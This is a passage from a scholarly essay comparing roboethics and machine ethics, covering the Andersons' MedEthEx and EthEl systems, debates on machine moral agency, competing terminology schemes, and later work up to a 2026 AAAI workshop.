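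Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four cases. The table gives the score for trying again minus the score for accepting, so a positive number means trying again scored higher.

| Patient's refusal | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +4 | +4 | −3 | Accept |
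| Refuses a drug that would only relieve some symptoms, because of false rumours about its safety | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept |
| Refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +2 | +2 | −2 | Try again |
| Refuses simple surgery for a disfiguring growth, probably because he is depressed | 0 | +4 | −2 | Try again |

The Andersons had concluded that the conflicts could not be settled by giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the results, because weights could not express how the duties are related. The antibiotic and chemotherapy cases show why. If the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy are *n*, *b* and *a*, then accepting the refusal of the antibiotic is right only if 3*a* is greater than 4*n* + 4*b*, so *a* must be greater than *n* + *b*. Trying again with the chemotherapy patient is right only if 2*n*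 + 2*b* is greater than 2*a*, so *a* must be less than *n* + *b*. No positive weights satisfy both conditions.

The Andersons and Armen therefore used inductive logic programming, a method that finds logical rules to fit a set of examples. Their program looked for conditions under which one action is ethically preferable to another. Its positive examples were the four cases, and its negative examples were the same cases with the actions swapped. It started with the most general rule possible, that every action is preferable to every other, then added and tightened conditions until the rule covered all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

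MedEthEx ended up with four sets of conditions, two of which can lead to trying again. Under these two, the health-care worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. Both sets require an autonomy difference of at least −2, to exclude fully autonomous decisions. One also requires a difference of at least +1 on nonmaleficence, and the other at least +3 on beneficence.

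The dilemma has only 18 possible cases, because there are three levels of possible harm, three levels of possible benefit, and two levels of autonomy. The rule gave the correct answer in all 14 cases that the Andersons had not used for training. The rule is to accept the refusal in all nine cases where the decision is fully autonomous, and to try again in the other nine, except in the two where there is no harm to prevent and at most a modest benefit.

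This is a respectable proof of concept. The program turned a few judgements into a general rule that people can read and criticise, and the Andersons believed nobody had stated this rule before. But the test was easy in some ways. The training cases were very informative because they included the mildest harm that justifies trying again and the benefits on either side of the dividing line. If all four had involved patients whose decisions were fully autonomous, the program would have had no example in which trying again was right. The correct answers came from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the team's own ethicist, so agreement with them is not an independent check.

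People must also still make the most difficult judgement. The user answers questions about the patient, and the program converts the answers into scores. If the user wrongly decides that a depressed patient's refusal is fully autonomous, MedEthEx will recommend accepting it. The test also provides no evidence about dilemmas with other duties or more than two options. Meier, Hein and colleagues in Munich later developed an algorithm for a wider range of medical dilemmas, which they describe in *METHAD*.

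The Andersons later used the same rule in EthEl, a system that reminds old people to take their medicine. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could cause, how much good the medicine should do, and how many hours it would take for the harm to occur or the benefit to disappear. As time passes, the scores for reminding the patient rise. EthEl issues a reminder when the rule favours one, and if the patient ignores it, EthEl contacts the doctor once the possible harm or loss of benefit is great enough. This partly answers the question of how hard a household robot should press a competent adult to take a pill.

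In 2007, the Andersons wrote that EthEl minimally qualified as an explicit ethical agent, while Moor wrote that an explicit ethical robot was still "futuristic". Both claims may be right, because EthEl applies a principle, but only to one narrow problem.

### Torrance on sentience and moral agency

A more basic objection is that no machine can be a moral agent in the full sense. Steve Torrance, in *A Robust View of Machine Ethics*, set out the argument at the symposium:

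1. Only beings that can feel can have moral duties or be owed them.
2. Only organisms can feel, though people might one day make artificial organisms.
3. A mere machine, however human it seems, therefore has no moral duties and is owed none.

He supported this with a theory from biology that an organism has purposes of its own because it actively keeps itself alive, whereas a machine has only the purposes people give it. On this view, a moral agent must have interests and a welfare of its own that matters.

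Torrance did not claim to have proved this, and he gave examples that count against it. In one, the owners of a ski resort might let a program decide each day whether a slope is safe to open. People might hold the program accountable in some sense for a bad decision, even though they don't believe it has interests.

The Andersons accepted that a machine would need intentions and some kind of free will to be morally responsible, but replied that it could act rightly without them. They thought a machine could take people's suffering into account without feeling anything itself, and pointed out that emotions often stop people from doing what is right. Moor made a similar point about consciousness, noting that a chess program plays chess without it. He considered robots' lack of common-sense knowledge a more serious problem.

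This reply is a convincing defence of programs such as MedEthEx, but Torrance did not object to them. He expected machines to be useful moral advisers, much as chess programs help players without understanding chess as a social activity. Allen and colleagues also set aside the question of genuine moral agency and asked only how to make machines act as if they were moral agents.

A practical problem about blame remains. If EthEl fails to call the doctor and a patient dies, EthEl cannot be held responsible for the death. Moor suggested that people could repair a robot that acts badly. Repairs might prevent another death, but the patient's family would still want to know which person was responsible for the first.

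### Hibbard on reinforcement learning

The symposium's organisers rejected a paper on super-intelligent machines by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, but invited him to present a poster. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, he complained that nobody had considered reinforcement learning, which he thought was the most important technique. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns from rewards which ones to repeat. Hibbard wanted designers to put ethics into the rewards.

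Hibbard reasoned that an intelligent machine must work out which of its many actions earned a reward, and builds a model of the world to do so. Its logic develops as part of that model. If designers add ethical rules in logical form, the machine may override them because of what it later learns from experience.

He exaggerated when he wrote that everyone except Guarini had discussed implementation in terms of logic. Rzepka and Araki used statistics, McLaren compared cases, and Jeremy uses arithmetic. But none of these is reinforcement learning, so his main complaint still applies to them. It matters less for MedEthEx, which only gives advice and has no rewards to pursue, than for the Andersons' long-term goal of machines that follow ethical principles themselves, if those machines also keep learning from their own actions.

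Michael Anderson's later comments suggest a reply to Hibbard. In the 2021 interview, Anderson doubted that anyone could guarantee the ethical behaviour of deep learning systems, which are large neural networks trained on great quantities of data, because their workings are opaque and nobody has vetted the data. The same worry applies to a machine that has learned its ethics from rewards, since it may have no stated principle for people to inspect. But a readable principle would not remove Hibbard's worry that a machine might not keep to it.

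Hibbard also objected that the symposium had largely ignored how intelligent machines would affect society, for example by causing nearly 100 per cent unemployment once they can do every job better and more cheaply than people. In Barcelona seven months earlier, Veruggio had raised the issue of job losses, but the Andersons had defined machine ethics as a study of how machines behave, so mass unemployment was largely outside its scope.

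## How the two programmes relate and how their names have been used

The two programmes ask questions that can be studied separately, though most practical problems involve both. Roboethicists can discuss mass unemployment without asking what any single robot should do. Similarly, who would sell a program was not something the Andersons had to consider when studying its choices. The table compares the two programmes as their founders first presented them.

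| | Roboethics | Machine ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct is at issue | Designers, manufacturers and users | The machine |
| What researchers produce | Recommendations, and proposals for standards and laws | Ethical principles that a computer can apply, and programs that apply them |
| Who answers for harm | People, though it is often unclear which | People, as long as machines lack intentions and free will |
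| Main assumption | People control robots well enough to answer for them | Ethicists agree on enough cases, and a computer can represent what they agree on |

The assumption behind roboethics is weakest for robots that learn, because it is hard to blame a designer for something she could not have foreseen. According to Capurro's survey, Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini discussed liability for damage caused by learning robots in a 2006 article, given how little people can predict or explain about them.

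Susan Leigh Anderson pointed out a further difficulty for machine ethics. Unlike a program that only advises people on how to treat each other, a robot that acts on ethical principles has to take account of its own moral status, because what it should do depends on whether its own interests count. Anderson and Anderson report that she expects this status to be particularly difficult to judge. In the 2021 interview with Anderson and colleagues, she said that until machines show the qualities of full ethical agents, people need not worry about respecting their autonomy.

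### One patient who refuses his medicine

Suppose a care robot reminds an old man to take his heart medicine, and he refuses. Under the Andersons' rule, the robot should accept a fully autonomous refusal. If he refuses out of an irrational fear, and missing the dose could do him any harm, the robot should try again. A robot that also worked like EthEl would call his doctor if he kept refusing and the possible harm became great enough.

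A roboethicist would want to know who set this rule. Two philosophers supplied most of the verdicts on the training cases, and the Andersons and Armen chose the duties and the scale. The patient's doctor entered how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon, and the manufacturer decided how the robot distinguishes fear from conviction. The patient had no part in any of these decisions, and he may never have agreed to the calls to his doctor.

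She would also ask who can inspect the rule. It is short enough for a relative to read, but the doctor's figures and the robot's record of the conversation are private. If the man then became seriously ill, an investigator would need some of this information to work out who was liable.

| What went wrong | What the investigator needs | Whom to question first |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor entered twelve hours as the time before harm occurs, and it was four | The robot's settings | The doctor |
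| The robot mistook "no" for "yes" | A recording of the conversation | The manufacturer |
| The robot mistook a frightened refusal for a considered one | The recording, and the robot's method of judging autonomy | The manufacturer, and whoever approved the robot for this patient |
| The robot applied the rule correctly, with a bad result | The rule | The people who chose it |

The investigator depends on both programmes. The readable rule comes from machine ethics, and the recording comes from the black box that the Genoa group recommended. She could learn what the robot did from the recording, but perhaps not why, and she could not tell from the rule alone whether the robot had followed it. Even with both, she would still need a way to divide the blame if the doctor and the manufacturer had each made a mistake.

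### An open boundary

In the Roadmap, Veruggio left the boundary between the two subjects open. He asked whether roboethics is "the ethics of robots or the ethics of robotic scientists", how far people can go in putting ethics into a robot, and whether "the need to implement Roboethics in robots" contradicts the development of robot autonomy. In the last question, roboethics is something engineers put into a machine, although he had said earlier in the document that his subject was human ethics.

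He was clearer that roboethics should come first, writing that without "a deep rooting of Roboethics in society", people would lack the premises for building an artificial ethics into robots' control systems. This was already doubtful as a claim about research, since the Andersons and Armen had built MedEthEx without waiting for society to adopt roboethics. It is more plausible as a claim about use, because a hospital using such a system would want to know who had approved its rule and who would be liable. The Andersons' choice of medicine also partly supports him, because medicine already had an applied ethics for people before they built the machine.

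The two groups had read some of the same authors. Veruggio's reference list includes Gips, Danielson, Hall and Wallach, all of whom later appeared in the Andersons' 2011 anthology. The list includes no papers from the AAAI symposium, which had taken place less than four months before the Genoa meeting. Veruggio did, however, name AAAI among the professional associations that used the word "roboethics". The Andersons mention neither Veruggio nor roboethics in the general introduction to their anthology, and he is not among its contributors.

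In that introduction, the Andersons contrasted ethics for machines with ethics for the people who use them, and called the latter "just one more domain of applied human ethics". This is a poor description of roboethics, because it leaves out designers and manufacturers. Yet a few paragraphs later they quoted Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, which warned, much as Veruggio had since Sanremo, that companies were developing smart homes "largely without ethical research" and that programmers should not be left to decide the ethical issues.

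### Attempts to fix the terms

In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2006) argued against treating the two subjects separately. He thought "ethics in robotics" could refer to the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, or the ethics of how people treat them. In his view, a good robot ethic should cover all three, because they are aspects of the single problem of how to distribute responsibility among people and machines that act together. The driver of an ordinary car, for example, takes most of the responsibility, but if designers automate the driving, they take over that responsibility.

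Asaro also rejected a sharp line between machines that are moral agents and machines that are not. He described a gradual scale:

- A robot has moral significance if its decisions matter morally, even if it makes them by rolling dice.
- It has moral intelligence if its designers have given it values or principles to reason with. Asaro thought people should then ask whose ethical system it is using, and in whose interests.
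- It has dynamic moral intelligence if it can learn new ethical lessons.
- It is a full moral agent only if it has further qualities, which might include consciousness or the ability to feel pain.

He pointed out that people already accept intermediate cases, such as children, who are responsible for some of what they do but cannot sign contracts. He worried most that people would move robots up the scale too early and so escape responsibility for what they themselves do through the robots.

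Asaro turned to law for practical answers. He argued that philosophers have no generally accepted moral theory, but courts still manage to settle who is responsible, even when the defendant is a corporation. This is sensible advice about what to do after an accident but less helpful beforehand, because the robot still needs a rule for the next time the old man refuses, whatever a court decides about compensating his family. Asaro would probably reply that legal requirements will be the first thing to compel engineers to build ethical robots, so the courts' decisions would eventually affect the rule.

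Veruggio preferred to separate the subjects and rank them. Veruggio, Solis and Van der Loos (2011), in *Roboethics: Ethics Applied to Robotics*, their editorial for a special issue of the Robotics and Automation Society's magazine, distinguished three levels:

- **Roboethics** is the applied ethics that deals with new questions raised by robotics.
- **Robot ethics**, or machine ethics, is the code of conduct that designers build into a robot.
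- **Robot's ethics** is the morality of a hypothetical robot with a conscience, which understands the consequences of its actions and chooses them freely.

The editors argued that people working in roboethics produce the guidelines for the robot's code. The robot is unaware of its creators' choices, so the creators bear the moral responsibility for what it does. Only a hypothetical robot with a conscience would be a moral agent. The editors thus ruled out Floridi's view that something without a mind can be a moral agent, a view Veruggio had listed in the Roadmap.

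The Andersons could accept much of this, since MedEthEx learned its rule from human verdicts. But they also hoped that programming an ethical theory would expose its faults, and if it did, people working on machine ethics would sometimes correct the guidelines they had received. The special issue did not strictly follow the editors' scheme, because it included an article by Powers on developing machine ethics in small steps.

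An obvious weakness of the scheme was that "robot ethics" and "robot's ethics" look and sound almost the same. Veruggio himself did not use the scheme consistently. In an essay published in 2012, he called "robot ethics" ambiguous and gave it three meanings, one of which was roboethics. In *Roboetica*, a set of conference slides, Veruggio (2015) returned to the 2011 scheme almost word for word, under the heading "Disambiguation".

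Marcello Guarini, another contributor to the 2005 symposium, pointed out in 2013 that the overlap between robot ethics and machine ethics depends on what counts as a robot. If software counts, the two have much the same subject. If a robot must be a physical machine that can move, machine ethics is broader. On that narrower definition, MedEthEx belongs to machine ethics but not to robot ethics, because it is only a program that gives advice. Guarini thought that one name might replace the other, that both might survive, or that both might disappear, and he did not try to predict which would happen.

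The psychologist Bertram Malle tried to bring the two subjects together in 2016. He used "robot ethics" for questions about how people should design, deploy and treat robots, and "machine morality" or "machine ethics" for those about the moral abilities a robot should have. He found that both subjects were growing but that researchers had often kept them apart. He counted 88 publications from 2005–2009 and 179 from 2010 to December 2014, but these totals do not measure how often researchers used each name.

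Malle proposed starting from the abilities that make up human moral competence and asking which of them engineers could build into a robot. He then discussed the ethics of designing, using and treating such a robot. This connects the two programmes well because it ties questions about people to particular features of the machine. For example, if engineers gave a care robot the ability to judge whether a patient's refusal is autonomous, others could ask whether the patient should have to submit to that judgement.

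Malle did not settle the names, however. He cited the 2011 work by Veruggio and his co-authors for the use of "robot ethics" to mean human ethics, although they had used the phrase for the code inside the robot. Moor had used it in a similar sense to theirs in 2007. Readers therefore have to check what each author means by the phrase.

| | Ethics of people who make and use robots | Ethics built into robots |
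|---|---|---|
| Moor, 2007 | | Robot ethics |
| Veruggio, Solis and Van der Loos, 2011 | Roboethics | Robot ethics or machine ethics |
| Veruggio, 2012 | Roboethics, or robot ethics | Robot ethics |
| Malle, 2016 | Robot ethics | Machine ethics or machine morality |

### Later uses of "roboethics"

"Roboethics" is still used, often with a wider meaning than Veruggio gave it. On a web page about the subject, the Institut de Robòtica i Informàtica Industrial, a research institute in Barcelona, treats roboethics and robot ethics as the same thing. It divides the field into three lines of research: roboethics "in the strict sense", machine ethics, and a speculative line on matters such as robots' rights. This makes machine ethics a part of roboethics, whereas Guarini had considered that robot ethics might become a part of machine ethics.

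The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank based in Vancouver, also put a machine ethics question to people under the name of roboethics. It asked who should die if a self-driving car cannot avoid killing someone, which is a question about the car's behaviour. In his 2015 slides, Veruggio described the initiative's plan for policy makers, engineers and users to discuss robots and contribute to their design online, much as volunteers write Wikipedia. Rzepka and Araki had also wanted robots to learn from popular opinion, but by counting words on the web. Asking people directly is probably better, though a majority can still be wrong.

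Some researchers now pursue Veruggio's original aims under the name "responsible robotics". *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) presents the results of a seminar held in Germany in September 2023. It cites the EURON Roadmap as a forerunner and states that its subject is "human responsibility", not the possible responsibility of machines. It recommends, for instance, that universities teach engineers about the misuse of their products and that companies explain what their robots cannot do.

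Their list of values resembles the EURON Roadmap's 13 principles and has the same weakness, because they did not try to rank the values. They went further than the Genoa group in one respect, by wanting robots to behave in ways that everyone affected has sufficient reason to accept, even people whose interests a robot overrides. To meet that standard, engineers would need a way for a robot to weigh one person's interests against another's, which is the problem the Andersons worked on.

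The people involved in the two programmes now overlap considerably. Powers, who presented his Kantian machine at the 2005 symposium, co-wrote the responsible robotics roadmap, as did Michael Fisher and Marija Slavkovik, who helped to organise a workshop on machine ethics in 2026. "Roboethics" also still appears in reference lists. For example, *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), a paper on social robots, cites Veruggio's 2006 conference paper on the Roadmap.

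### Later uses of "machine ethics"

The meaning of "machine ethics" has become less certain. In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson said that he and Susan Leigh Anderson saw "little difference between AI Ethics and Machine Ethics", since all AI runs on machines. The one difference he mentioned was that AI ethics concentrates on problems with deep learning. His view is surprising because he had defined his field by contrast with the ethics of using machines, and much of AI ethics is about what people do with AI. But he was answering briefly in conversation, and elsewhere in the interview he still gave the project's goal as "having machines behave ethically towards us".

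*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey article, raises the more serious doubt of whether machine ethics is a consistent notion. It also finds it unclear whether machine ethics is meant to be all of AI ethics or a part of it. On a weak definition, a machine can "have ethics" without reflecting, or perhaps without even acting, which most people would not consider enough. On a strong definition, it must be a real moral agent, and there may be no such machines. The article therefore does not discuss machine ethics separately.

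The explicit ethical agents that the Andersons want to build fall between these two definitions. Even if such machines do not have ethics, the engineer of a care robot still has to decide what it should do when a patient refuses a pill.

The survey article also criticises the inference that people need machine ethics simply because machines act in ethically relevant ways. This is a good objection to some of the Andersons' examples, such as the household robot that tells its owner she doesn't love it any more, because the designers need only delete that line. The objection is weaker against their argument from unforeseen situations.

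Others use the term with more confidence. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) uses it for the questions involved in building artificial moral agents. The paper describes a robot or program that learns from rewards but has a separate ethics module, which reasons about what it should do. One reason for the separate module is that a designer who puts ethics into the rewards alone tends to end up judging actions purely by their consequences. This is a problem for Hibbard's 2005 proposal, though he might reply that a machine could still learn to override the module.

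### The AAAI workshop of January 2026

AAAI held a workshop on machine ethics in Singapore on 26 January 2026. Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues, in *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop*, trace the field in computer science to the 2005 AAAI symposium and define it in nearly the same words as the Andersons. Rzepka, one of the workshop's organisers, is also a personal link to the symposium. The workshop received 23 submissions and accepted 11, ten of which are in the proceedings. The 2005 symposium produced more papers, but it lasted three days instead of one.

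Part of the programme would have been familiar in 2005. The organisers invited work on specifying a machine's ethical rules and proving that it follows them, as Bringsjord and his colleagues had proposed. In an invited talk, Elizaveta Tennant argued that a machine that only learns may imitate moral behaviour without understanding what is at stake, and proposed combining learning with formal rules.

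The newer part was "emergent machine ethics", the study of ethics that develops among AI systems as they interact. Another speaker, Mizuki Oka, argued that current methods impose fixed values on AI and cannot keep up with the variety of human values. She wanted people and AI systems to develop shared meanings.

This approach makes the roboethicist's questions about the care robot much harder to answer. The Andersons can name the people who supplied MedEthEx's verdicts, and anyone can read its rule. If a group of care robots developed their own norm for handling patients who refuse medicine, no single person would have set it, and perhaps nobody could state it. The workshop's panel discussed a possible partial remedy, letting people specify the values of the AI agents they use. The old man could then decide when the robot may call his doctor, but somebody would still have to decide what the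 robot should do if he made that choice while frightened or confused.
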